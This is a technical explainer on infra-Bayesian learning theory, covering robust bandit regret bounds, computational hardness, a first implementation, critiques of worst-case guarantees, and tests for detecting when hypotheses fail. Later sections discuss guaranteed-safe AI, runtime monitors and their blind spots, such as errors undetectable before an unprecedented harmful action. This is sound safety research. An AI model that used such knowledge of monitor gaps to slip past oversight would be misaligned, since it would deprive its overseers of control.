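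The agent's regret over N rounds is N times the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's lowest expected total reward in any environment that hypothesis allows. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, supplier A delivers on time with a probability between 60% and 90%, and supplier B with a probability between 40% and 100%. The best worst-case value is A's 60%, so regret over 1,000 orders is measured against 600 on-time deliveries.

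An agnostic learner has a different comparator, usually the single action that would have done best against what nature actually did. If B would have delivered all 1,000 orders on time, an agent that always uses A and delivers 600 on time falls 400 short of that comparator, although it meets the robust standard.

With two suppliers, an agnostic bandit algorithm would satisfy both standards, because the best supplier in hindsight has an expected total of at least 600. Robust bandits become useful when there are too many actions to try, or when each action is a whole strategy for an episode. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of problems of the second kind in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This lower bound does not apply to regret measured against the worst-case comparator.

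When there are only a few actions, the simplest learning method resembles one for ordinary bandits. The agent mostly takes the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Nature can try to mislead the agent by letting B do well at first and badly later, but the agent switches to A once B's average drops below A's. A's average can't stay below 60%, so the agent's average can't either in the long run.

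### The regret bounds and their conditions

Kosoy's main example of a problem with too many actions is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and their choice may depend on the weather, new films or the lights themselves. Each hypothesis fixes the average number of trips to the two places combined and the average on a third road, but leaves the split between beach and cinema open. An ordinary bandit model would need a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights. An agnostic bandit model would need the quality of the traffic to depend on the settings in a regular way, and this regularity fails if drivers suddenly change their habits when a light gets slightly slower.

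Kosoy proves a regret bound under four conditions:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, as in "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A fixed number D of unknown parameters determines the hypothesis, and they enter the equations linearly.

The regret over N rounds is then at most of order (R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with N. W is the number of independent equations, and R depends on the scale of the parameters. S measures the angle at which the equations meet the boundary of the possible outcomes, and the bound becomes useless as this angle approaches zero. The number of actions does not appear in the bound. Regret grows only logarithmically with N if every hypothesis that could lead the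 agent to take a bad action makes predictions about that action that clearly conflict with the truth.

The second condition excludes many natural hypotheses, such as "the average reward is at least 0.6" when the agent observes only the reward. Kosoy found that simple classes of such inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

The algorithm pessimistically scores each hypothesis by the highest value an action can guarantee in the worst case, then optimistically acts on the hypothesis with the highest score. It repeats the recommended action until the average outcome is a good enough test of its hypotheses, and discards those that no longer fit. Like other optimistic methods, it does not protect against traps.

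Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to credal sets of any shape. They define a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient* from ordinary bandit theory, which measures how much reward an agent can lose to hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current forecast. If this coefficient shrinks fast enough as the forecast improves, and a good enough forecasting method exists, regret grows more slowly than time. If it shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can keep regret below time raised to any fixed power less than 1.

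For Kosoy's linear problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D² to D, a tenfold improvement with ten parameters. They also study episodes in which the agent moves between S states for H steps with A actions available, while nature picks each transition from a credal set. If nature can keep the expected reward of an episode to at most 1, the regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, the new bound is 2,000√T. Because the comparator earns at most 1 per episode, this bound guarantees nothing until about four million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

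### A market of partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy's forecasting method for finite classes works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor whose wealth serves as its posterior weight. A true hypothesis tends to win money whenever the market's forecast lies outside that hypothesis's credal set. The method sets its forecasts so that total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning indefinitely. With 1,000 hypotheses, the forecast's total error relative to any true hypothesis is at most ln(2 × 1,000/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 1% that is 12.2, where the largest possible error in one round is 1. The bound is close to the Bayesian one for complete hypotheses.

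A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, the action always earns 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast fits the hypothesis perfectly, but it could stay too high forever. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that wins money when the forecasts overestimate the reward.

This market can weigh the partial theory that the Bayesian guardrail could not use. In that earlier example, theory B was right about the danger of advance payments but lost its weight to theory A on ordinary orders. Suppose we replace B with a credal set that requires an advance payment to have at least a 30% chance of emptying the account and places no restriction on ordinary orders. Every forecast about an ordinary order lies inside this set, so the partial hypothesis neither wins nor loses money on ordinary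 orders and still has its starting wealth after a million of them. If it and A are equally wealthy, and we leave out the auxiliary bettors, the market puts the risk that an advance payment empties the account at about 8%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the payment.

Appel and Kosoy use the forecasts to choose actions with low regret and do not propose such a guardrail. Their algorithm may well try an advance payment to find out what happens.

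### Several possible labels

Partial hypotheses can also help a learner that only makes predictions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns a set of possible labels to every input, without probabilities. For example, the laws of physics allow a car at rest to stay where it is or to accelerate up to some limit, and the driver decides which. The learner also predicts a set of labels. It makes an *overconfidence* mistake if the actual label is not in its set, and an *underconfidence* mistake if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

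The best mistake bound a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, grows roughly like √N or grows in proportion to N, depending on the hypothesis class. For a finite class, it is at most the number of hypotheses minus one, and it can be that high. For example, suppose there are a thousand suppliers, and under hypothesis k the supervisor always allows orders from supplier k and may do anything with the rest. If the filter predicts "allow" for a supplier and the supervisor forbids the order, that mistake rules out only one hypothesis. If the filter predicts "allow or forbid", it may be underconfident, and no verdict will reveal this. An opponent can therefore force 999 mistakes. If each of the thousand hypotheses instead gave a single label for every order, a learner could guarantee at most nine mistakes.

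Kosoy assumes that all the labels fit some hypothesis in the class and does not address the agnostic case, in which they may not. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the learner gives one answer and several may be acceptable, and includes an agnostic version.

### What must still be true

All these regret and mistake bounds assume that at least one partial hypothesis in the class is true. In a robust bandit, this means that after every possible history and for every action, the real distribution of outcomes lies in the hypothesis's credal set. Appel and Kosoy describe this as a "much weaker and more realistic" form of realizability.

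Assuming that some credal set contains the truth is weaker than ordinary realizability, because an ordinary hypothesis is a credal set with one member, and adding members can only make it easier for the set to contain the truth. An agent's hypotheses can leave out the agent itself and any other learners, the main obstacles to complete hypotheses. They can also leave out regions where a model breaks down. Appel and Kosoy point out that bounds with an approximation error usually require the model to be accurate everywhere. Real approximations often fail outside particular regions.

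A simple partial hypothesis can be true of a complicated world. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, each bit in a sequence is 1 if no square number above 1 divides its position, and 0 otherwise. No process with finitely many states produces this sequence. But a learner can easily represent the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, which is true and determines a third of the bits.

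Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and a learner with low regret under all of them does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose a class contains the hypotheses "the supplier delivers on time with a probability of at least p" for p = 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. If the real probability varies between 92% and 97%, no hypothesis with a constant probability is true, but "at least 90%" is, so a low-regret learner that can always use this supplier gets about 90% or more of its orders on time. If the real probability sometimes drops to 82%, the guarantee falls to 80%.

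The assumption still matters, because the strength of the guarantee depends on which hypotheses are true. Anyone can satisfy the assumption by including "at least 0%", which can never be false, but that hypothesis doesn't guarantee any deliveries. A designer has to find hypotheses that are vague enough to be true but precise enough to rule out the outcomes that matter.

Like a class of price limits, a class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses can fail because it ignores who the supplier is. Consider the hypothesis that the supervisor allows each order below $200 with a probability of at least 99%, and suppose the supervisor in fact blocks such orders only when they come from a sanctioned supplier. If one order in a thousand comes from that supplier, at random, the hypothesis is true. If the supplier can choose when to submit its orders, the probability on those occasions is zero and the hypothesis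 is false. When every informative hypothesis in the class ignores suppliers in this way, only the uninformative ones are true, and the regret bound guarantees almost nothing.

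## How much do infra-Bayesian guarantees deliver?

Even if an agent's hypothesis class contains a true and informative partial hypothesis, a regret bound is only useful if a computer can run the algorithm it applies to. Kosoy's original bounds for robust bandits did not limit computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented a fast algorithm for one simple class of problems and proved that several slightly more general classes almost certainly have no fast algorithm.

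### A fast algorithm for linear robust bandits

In the simple class, the possible actions form a ball, and so do the possible outcomes. The reward is a linear function of both. As in Kosoy's traffic example, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the action to the average outcome. Kosoy and Pathak's learner has regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its computing time grows polynomially with T and the size of the problem. No learner can improve on the √T rate, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which regret of that order is unavoidable.

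A simpler version with higher regret shows the main idea. The learner keeps a set of combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. The set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and starts out tiny. The learner divides its time into blocks of n rounds, and each block goes as follows:

1. If there is an action for which the ellipsoid contains no outcome at all, the learner picks that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case among the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
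2. It repeats this action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

A small ellipsoid leaves nature few choices, so the learner starts out too optimistic about the worst case. If a block's average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has received at least the worst-case reward it expected, and the block adds only about √n to the regret. If the average lies outside, the block may add about n. Such blocks are rare, because each one leads the learner to stretch the ellipsoid, which multiplies its volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume is bounded. Total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 are best and give regret of order 10,000.

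The learner may never discover everything that nature could do. If nature never uses some of its options, the ellipsoid doesn't grow in the corresponding directions, and the learner does no worse as a result.

The full version ends a block as soon as there is enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, which lowers the regret over a million rounds to order 1,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

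These figures leave out large factors. Suppose actions and outcomes are two-dimensional, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the geometry is as favourable as possible. With the settings in the proof, the explicit bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 200 billion rounds. The actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

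Kosoy and Pathak then varied the class. A *simplex* is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions.

| Actions | Outcomes | Equations | Is there a fast learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes, because only the few corners matter |
| Cube | Ball | Linear | No, NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | No, NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | The outcome's coefficients depend on the action | No, NP-hard |

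A fast algorithm for an *NP-hard* problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, such as dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on different teams. Almost all computer scientists believe these problems have no fast algorithms.

The proof for the cube turns this puzzle into a robust bandit. An action assigns each person a number between −1 and 1. Under a certain hypothesis, an action's worst-case reward increases with the sum of the squared differences between rivals' numbers. The best action is always a corner of the cube, where each person's number is either −1 or 1, and these two values represent the two teams. For 100 people, the cube has 200 faces but about 10^30 corners.

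In this example, planning is hard: even an agent that knows the true hypothesis has difficulty finding the best action. A fast learner would make planning fast, because a planner could simulate nature under the known hypothesis, let the learner play against it for long enough, and pick one of the learner's actions at random. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

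The hard cases arise naturally. If a city can set each traffic light anywhere between its own minimum and maximum, the possible settings form a box like the cube. If a hypothesis restricts the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, the average outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy's original class also allows the equations in the last row of the table, so no fast learner can handle all of it. Any setting that includes one of these problems is at least as hard.

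NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so fast algorithms may still work on typical problems. Kosoy and Pathak leave open which other classes have fast learners and whether their method extends to Appel and Kosoy's framework, where actions can affect later steps.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles problems that have few possible outcomes and in which its actions don't affect later rounds. It stores only the corner points of each set of distributions, which are enough to find the worst case. When each set contains a single distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

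The main experiment uses a bandit with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, a reward of −1,000, which can't happen in a "safe" world. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky but ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents assign the risky world a prior probability. A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best.

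| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior weight of risk 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior weight of risk 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior weight of risk 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn from its posterior, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior weight. That agent still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

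The reported regrets imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the better arm caused a catastrophe 1% of the time in risky worlds. If a Bayesian gives the risky world weight a, the better arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10a, compared with 0.3 for the other. Any weight above 4% therefore makes the Bayesian avoid that arm. Only a Bayesian that was already fairly sure it was in a safe world would make the mistake in the third row.

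The experiment barely tests realizability, because the Bayesian agent's class contained the risky world in every case. Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior misspecified, but only the prior weight is wrong, and no hypothesis is missing. If neither agent had considered the risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent would also have preferred the better arm. The dangerous arm is also not strictly a trap, because the agent keeps playing after a catastrophe.

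In the mostly safe worlds, the median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100, even though it had worked out which arm was better. The Bayesian agent lost 1,000 to a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, an average loss of 15 per run, so by the experiment's own scoring the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost more than it saved. That would change if a catastrophe were much worse than −1,000.

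Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment reacts to the agent's policy. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible dollar. Beforehand, a predictor puts $10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the dollar. The agent correctly left the dollar whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the test shows that it can plan in such an environment but doesn't show whether it can learn about one.

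### The cost of choosing by the worst case

In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round in any way. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first has paid more for thousands of rounds. They argue that this is justified because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and lower its reward once the agent switches. But if the probabilities are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gives up an average of 0.3 per round forever.

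An agent can achieve low regret in a robust bandit without being so inflexible. With only two arms, an agnostic algorithm would also meet the robust standard, as in the earlier supplier example. Over 10,000 rounds, its total reward would be at most a few hundred below 4,000, which is an average of 0.4 per round. If the probabilities were always 0.7 and 0.4, it would earn well over 2,000 more than the infra-Bayesian agent.

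Averaging over the credal set would make the agent less pessimistic, but it would lose the guarantee. The lowest value in the set is a guaranteed minimum whenever the set contains the truth, whereas the average can be higher than the true value. Suppose supplier A delivers on time with a probability between 65% and 70%, and supplier B with a probability between 40% and 100%. If every value in a range counts equally, B looks better, at 70% against 67.5%, but its real probability could be 40% every time. An agent that averages is also an ordinary Bayesian again, because the average of several distributions is itself a single distribution.

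How much the agent gives up for this guarantee depends on how wide the credal set is. Say an order earns $10 if the supplier delivers and loses $200 if not. If the set allows a failure rate of up to 3%, the worst case is an average gain of $3.70, and the agent places the order. If the set allows up to 5%, the worst case is an average loss of 50 cents, and the agent never orders, however reliable the supplier is. But if a shortage raises the real failure rate to 10%, the 3% limit is false, and an agent relying on it loses an average of $11 per order.

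Including several limits in the class helps only partly. A thousand orders with a failure rate of 2% are consistent with both a 3% limit and a 10% limit, so they can't show that the 3% limit will hold in a shortage. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is optimistic, and such a learner would act on the 3% limit until enough failures refuted it. An agent that gave both limits equal weight and considered only the next order would expect to lose $3.65 by ordering. It would not order, so it would never get the data that might change its decision.

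*Robust Markov decision processes*, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui studied in 2005, have the same difficulty. An ordinary Markov decision process gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The robust version gives a set of possible probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case. As Aryal and colleagues explain, these models usually assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, while infra-Bayesianism allows it to.

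Designers often choose a separate set for each state and action because this makes planning easier, but the combined worst case can be unrealistic. Suppose a shipment passes through ten stages, and each succeeds with a probability between 90% and 99%. If every stage can be at its worst at once, the shipment may arrive only 35% of the time. If at most one stage can fall below 99%, it arrives at least 82% of the time. This restriction makes the model much more useful, but the model would be false if a storm could disrupt several stages together.

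### When things go better than the worst case

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi considers infra-Bayesianism an improvement on classical learning theory but calls its general guarantees "pretty weak". One reason is that when things go better than the worst case, an agent can waste the difference and still have no regret.

In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Its hypotheses constrain little else in its life, so it prepares for the worst everywhere else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. The agent is now doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

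A more formal version uses the same alternating observations on which an ordinary learner failed. Each observation of 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, and one of its two actions adds a loss of 1 without any benefit. The hypotheses only limit the probability of a 1 after each action. Suppose the agent's policy is to take the wasteful action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. If a hypothesis keeps the probability of a 1 below 99%, a long alternation is very unlikely. If it allows 99% or more, the observation could be 1 in almost every round, for an average loss of nearly 10. Alternation would give an average loss of only 6, including the waste, so it isn't the worst case. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, yet it wastes 1 per round if the observations do alternate.

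More detailed hypotheses can rule out such a policy. In the earlier sequence with zeros at all multiples of square numbers above 1, about 61% of the bits are 1, so a policy that takes the wasteful action loses 7.08 per round. If the class includes the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, nature can make a sensible policy lose at most 6.67 per round under that hypothesis. The wasteful policy then has substantial regret, so a low-regret learner cannot follow it. But if the hypothesis covers only the multiples of 4, nature can make any policy lose 7.5 per round. The wasteful policy loses less than that, so low regret does not rule it out.

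Matolcsi suspects that a good hypothesis class would need many very detailed hypotheses, and doubts that anyone can say how detailed they must be or whether they would fit inside an agent smaller than its environment.

One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else has an average loss of at most c". Matolcsi objects that someone has to specify the averaging period. If it is 100 rounds, increasingly long runs of good and bad luck will eventually make every informative hypothesis of this kind false. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypotheses depend on how long the agent lives, and testing some of them would harm the agent too much. For example, to test "the stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold", an agent would have to spend half its life touching the stove.

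Kosoy replied to the post, arguing that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which any agent must do to learn, and that early chemists mixing substances may also have looked foolish to onlookers. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that it was strange for good weather to remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out the behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it.

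Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement. A policy is *robustly optimal* for a hypothesis if it is the limit of the best policies for noisy versions of that hypothesis as the noise goes to zero. Noise makes every observation possible, so the policy must also act well after observations that the hypothesis would otherwise exclude. But two partial hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true while no policy is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may always need to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never rule out every way that doing so might help.

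Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich in detail and practical to compute with. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing time nearly qualifies, and deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many fields. An agent might also represent hypotheses symbolically, as people do. Kosoy and Pathak's later results make this assumption look less secure, since even small classes of partial hypotheses can be intractable in the worst case. However, deep learning succeeds on the problems people actually give it, which may be much easier than the worst case.

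The theory does not address traps, as Matolcsi points out. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is just as hard for an infra-Bayesian agent, because an ordinary environment is a credal set with one member. Kosoy and Pathak's learner would be dangerous in a world with traps, since it first tries any action for which it has no possible outcome. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning handles traps by asking an adviser, but its guarantee requires the hypothesis class to contain a complete and true description of the environment. Neither guarantee covers an agent that faces traps and has only partial hypotheses.

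## Can the learner or its designers tell that realizability has failed?

Designers want to detect any failure of realizability before the system does harm. Statisticians have good tests of whether a model fits the data the system has already seen, but checking whether it will fit new situations is much harder.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

In a *posterior predictive check*, designers use the fitted model to simulate many data sets, then compare a statistic of the real data with its values in the simulated data. If the real value is very unusual under the model, the model is probably wrong.

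Suppose the supervisor who decides on orders in batches of ten has forbidden half of 10,000 orders, and a filter assumes the verdicts are independent. In the simulated data, the verdict changes from one order to the next about 5,000 times, give or take 50. In the real data it changes only about 500 times, so the check exposes the error.

But the filter passes easily if the designers compare the share of forbidden orders instead, because it estimated this share from the same data. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, avoid this double use of the data by fitting the model to one part and checking it on the rest. If the filter learns the share from the first 5,000 verdicts and the designers check it on the other 5,000, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm detects the error about 54% of the time.

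In one of Moran and colleagues' examples, a model with 100 coefficients and a very loose prior overfits 50 data points. The ordinary check accepts the model, but the holdout check rejects it. Dutta and Moran (2026) report in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* that the holdout check also has the stated false-alarm rate in large samples under standard conditions, while the ordinary check does not. But holding out data leaves less for fitting the model, which may make errors harder to detect, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out.

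### Betting against the hypotheses

Designers who monitor a running system will want to test it repeatedly, but each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 flips of a fair coin and tests its fairness at five points, with a 5% limit on the false alarm rate each time. At least one test gives a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A betting test with the same limit gives a false alarm in only 3.1% of runs, even though it can stop after any flip.

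In a betting test, a bettor starts with $1 and bets on each observation at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, by Ville's inequality. The test in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) therefore rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when the bettor reaches $20. To test a whole class of hypotheses, the bettor plays a separate game against each one and counts only the lowest winnings, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. A common version compares the bettor's predictions with those of the best-fitting hypothesis. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) shows that a similar comparison gives a valid test for almost any class in which a program can find the best fit.

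For example, suppose every hypothesis in the filter's class combines a price limit with a 5% chance that the supervisor slips. In fact the supervisor never slips, but allows orders above $200 from registered suppliers, so even the best limit is wrong on 10% of orders. The bettor bets that 10% of verdicts will depart from the limit. Each departure doubles the bettor's money, and every other verdict multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The bet is fair because, if the hypothesis were true, the average multiplier would be 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1.

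The designers set the alarm at $100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% over the system's whole life. Against the $200 limit, the log of the bettor's money grows by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054, or about 0.0207 nats per order. Reaching $100 takes ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or roughly 220 orders. The other limits are wrong more often, so the bettor reaches $100 against them sooner. By the time the alarm goes off, the filter has made about 22 errors.

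A smaller error takes far longer to detect. If 5.1% of verdicts departed from the best limit instead of 10%, the bettor would need about 440,000 orders. A better-designed bet helps only if it uses something the hypotheses leave out. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) shows that, for a low false-alarm limit α, the best tests need about ln(1/α)/D observations, where D is the KL divergence from the truth to the closest hypothesis. Tests designed to work for any class can need a few times more observations.

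A bettor who suspects that registration matters can do much better. Under the $200 limit, there is a 5% chance that the supervisor allows a large order from a registered supplier. If the bettor bets that the chance is 95%, each such order the supervisor allows multiplies the bettor's money by 19. Two are enough, and they arrive within about 20 orders on average.

But a bad bet can lose money even when the hypothesis is false. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the hypothesis gives an event a probability of 50%, the true probability is 55%, and a bettor who bets as if it were 80% typically loses about 14% per observation. The usual solution is to split the dollar among many strategies. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) does this for models in physics, where the total grows without limit if even one strategy matches the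 structure of the error. But if 100 strategies start with a cent each, the one that bets on 10% departures would need about 440 orders instead of 220.

But no strategy can refute a class that is too large. For any finite sequence of verdicts, the class of all computable worlds contains a hypothesis that predicts each one with certainty. The bettor can't win money from that hypothesis, so the lowest winnings never rise above $1. Designers who choose such a class to make realizability more plausible therefore can't test realizability this way.

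### Errors in situations not yet met

In the earlier guardrail example, theory A put the chance that an advance payment empties the account at one in a million instead of 30%. Suppose the theory is exactly right about ordinary orders and nobody has made an advance payment yet. Then the data so far have the same distribution as they would if the theory were completely true. Any test with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% therefore has at most a 1% chance of detecting the error, even after a million more ordinary orders.

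Situations that are merely rare cause a milder version of the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. A car with a true failure rate of one per million miles would have a 37% chance of doing this. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Even then, the result applies only to similar conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

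Dangerous situations are often missing from the data because people and careful systems avoid them. An agent that searches through thousands of plans may then find an untried one whose risk the model underestimates.

### Is the safety argument circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, uses this difficulty to criticize the Bayesian harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues. To verify realizability for a system that acts in the open world, designers would have to show that the hypothesis class contains a theory accurate enough about everything relevant to harm. According to the post, this is the same safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post still describes the bound as a real theorem and a useful first step.

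The charge is convincing for open-ended systems but too strong in general. Someone may have good reason to believe that a supervisor uses one of a thousand price limits, even if they don't know which one. The theorem is then useful because it turns confidence in the class into a limit on harm. A false theory is also enough for the guardrail if it never underestimates harm and stays in the top set. But designers can't confirm this weaker condition with ordinary data either.

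Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately. In their approach, a *verifier* checks that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit.

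They also argue that a model can be conservative instead of exact, allowing for more dangers than really exist. For people, who are very hard to predict, it can list possible behaviours, and the verifier checks that the system is safe under each of them. This works like a credal set, and it fails in the same way if someone does something not on the list.

A designer can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in 10,000. It is hard to justify a value of ε for situations nobody has observed.

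Their boldest reply is that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an AI needs to predict only the parts of the world that its own plan depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan. And even if some AI could build a sufficiently accurate model, that wouldn't help designers who don't have it.

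### Switching to a safe mode

Designers can also keep checking the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car with monitors that check whether the model's assumptions about things like weather and traffic still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has to meet fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions.

A betting test could monitor for realizability failure, but it reacts only after predictions have failed. That may be acceptable when each error costs a few dollars, but if the first advance payment empties the account, the test reacts too late to prevent the loss.

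The monitor therefore also has to look ahead, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. It could block the first advance payment simply because the model has no data on such payments. This works only if someone has specified that the payment method matters, since a monitor that checks only prices would treat the payment as an ordinary $50 order. The safe mode must also be safe in practice. Stopping is usually an option for a purchasing agent, but not for a plane in flight.

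### Safe Bayesian optimization

Engineers have met all these problems in *safe Bayesian optimization*, a way to tune machines in as few trials as possible without ever trying a setting whose performance falls below a safety threshold. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe. After each trial, it calculates a range for the performance of every other setting, and it tries only those it can show will perform above the threshold.

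The ranges are valid only if the designer knows an upper limit on the *RKHS norm* of the function that links settings to performance. RKHS stands for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", the set of functions the method considers. The norm measures how complex the function is, relative to a chosen notion of smoothness. The hypothesis class is in effect every function with a norm below the limit, so if the designer guesses too low, the true function is outside the class.

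Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens then. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. For the versions with a stated norm, the theory was supposed to keep the chance of an unsafe trial below 1%.

| Algorithm | Runs that could not start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
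|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ranges set by a rule of thumb | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, but with the guess of 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe, even though the guess looks acceptable on average. A designer can't just guess high, because the algorithm then often can't explore at all. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation set the limit on the norm by a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. They also found no way to derive the limit from what engineers typically know. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt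 are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a limit.

Their own algorithm, LoSBO, replaces the norm with two assumptions that engineers can interpret more easily: a limit L on how steeply performance can change and a limit E on measurement error. Suppose the threshold is 5, E is 1 and a setting has a measured performance of 10, so its true performance is at least 9. If L is 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 2 units performs at 9 − 2 × 2 = 5 or better and is safe to try. LoSBO still uses a statistical model to choose which safe setting to try next, but an error in that model can't make it try an unsafe one.

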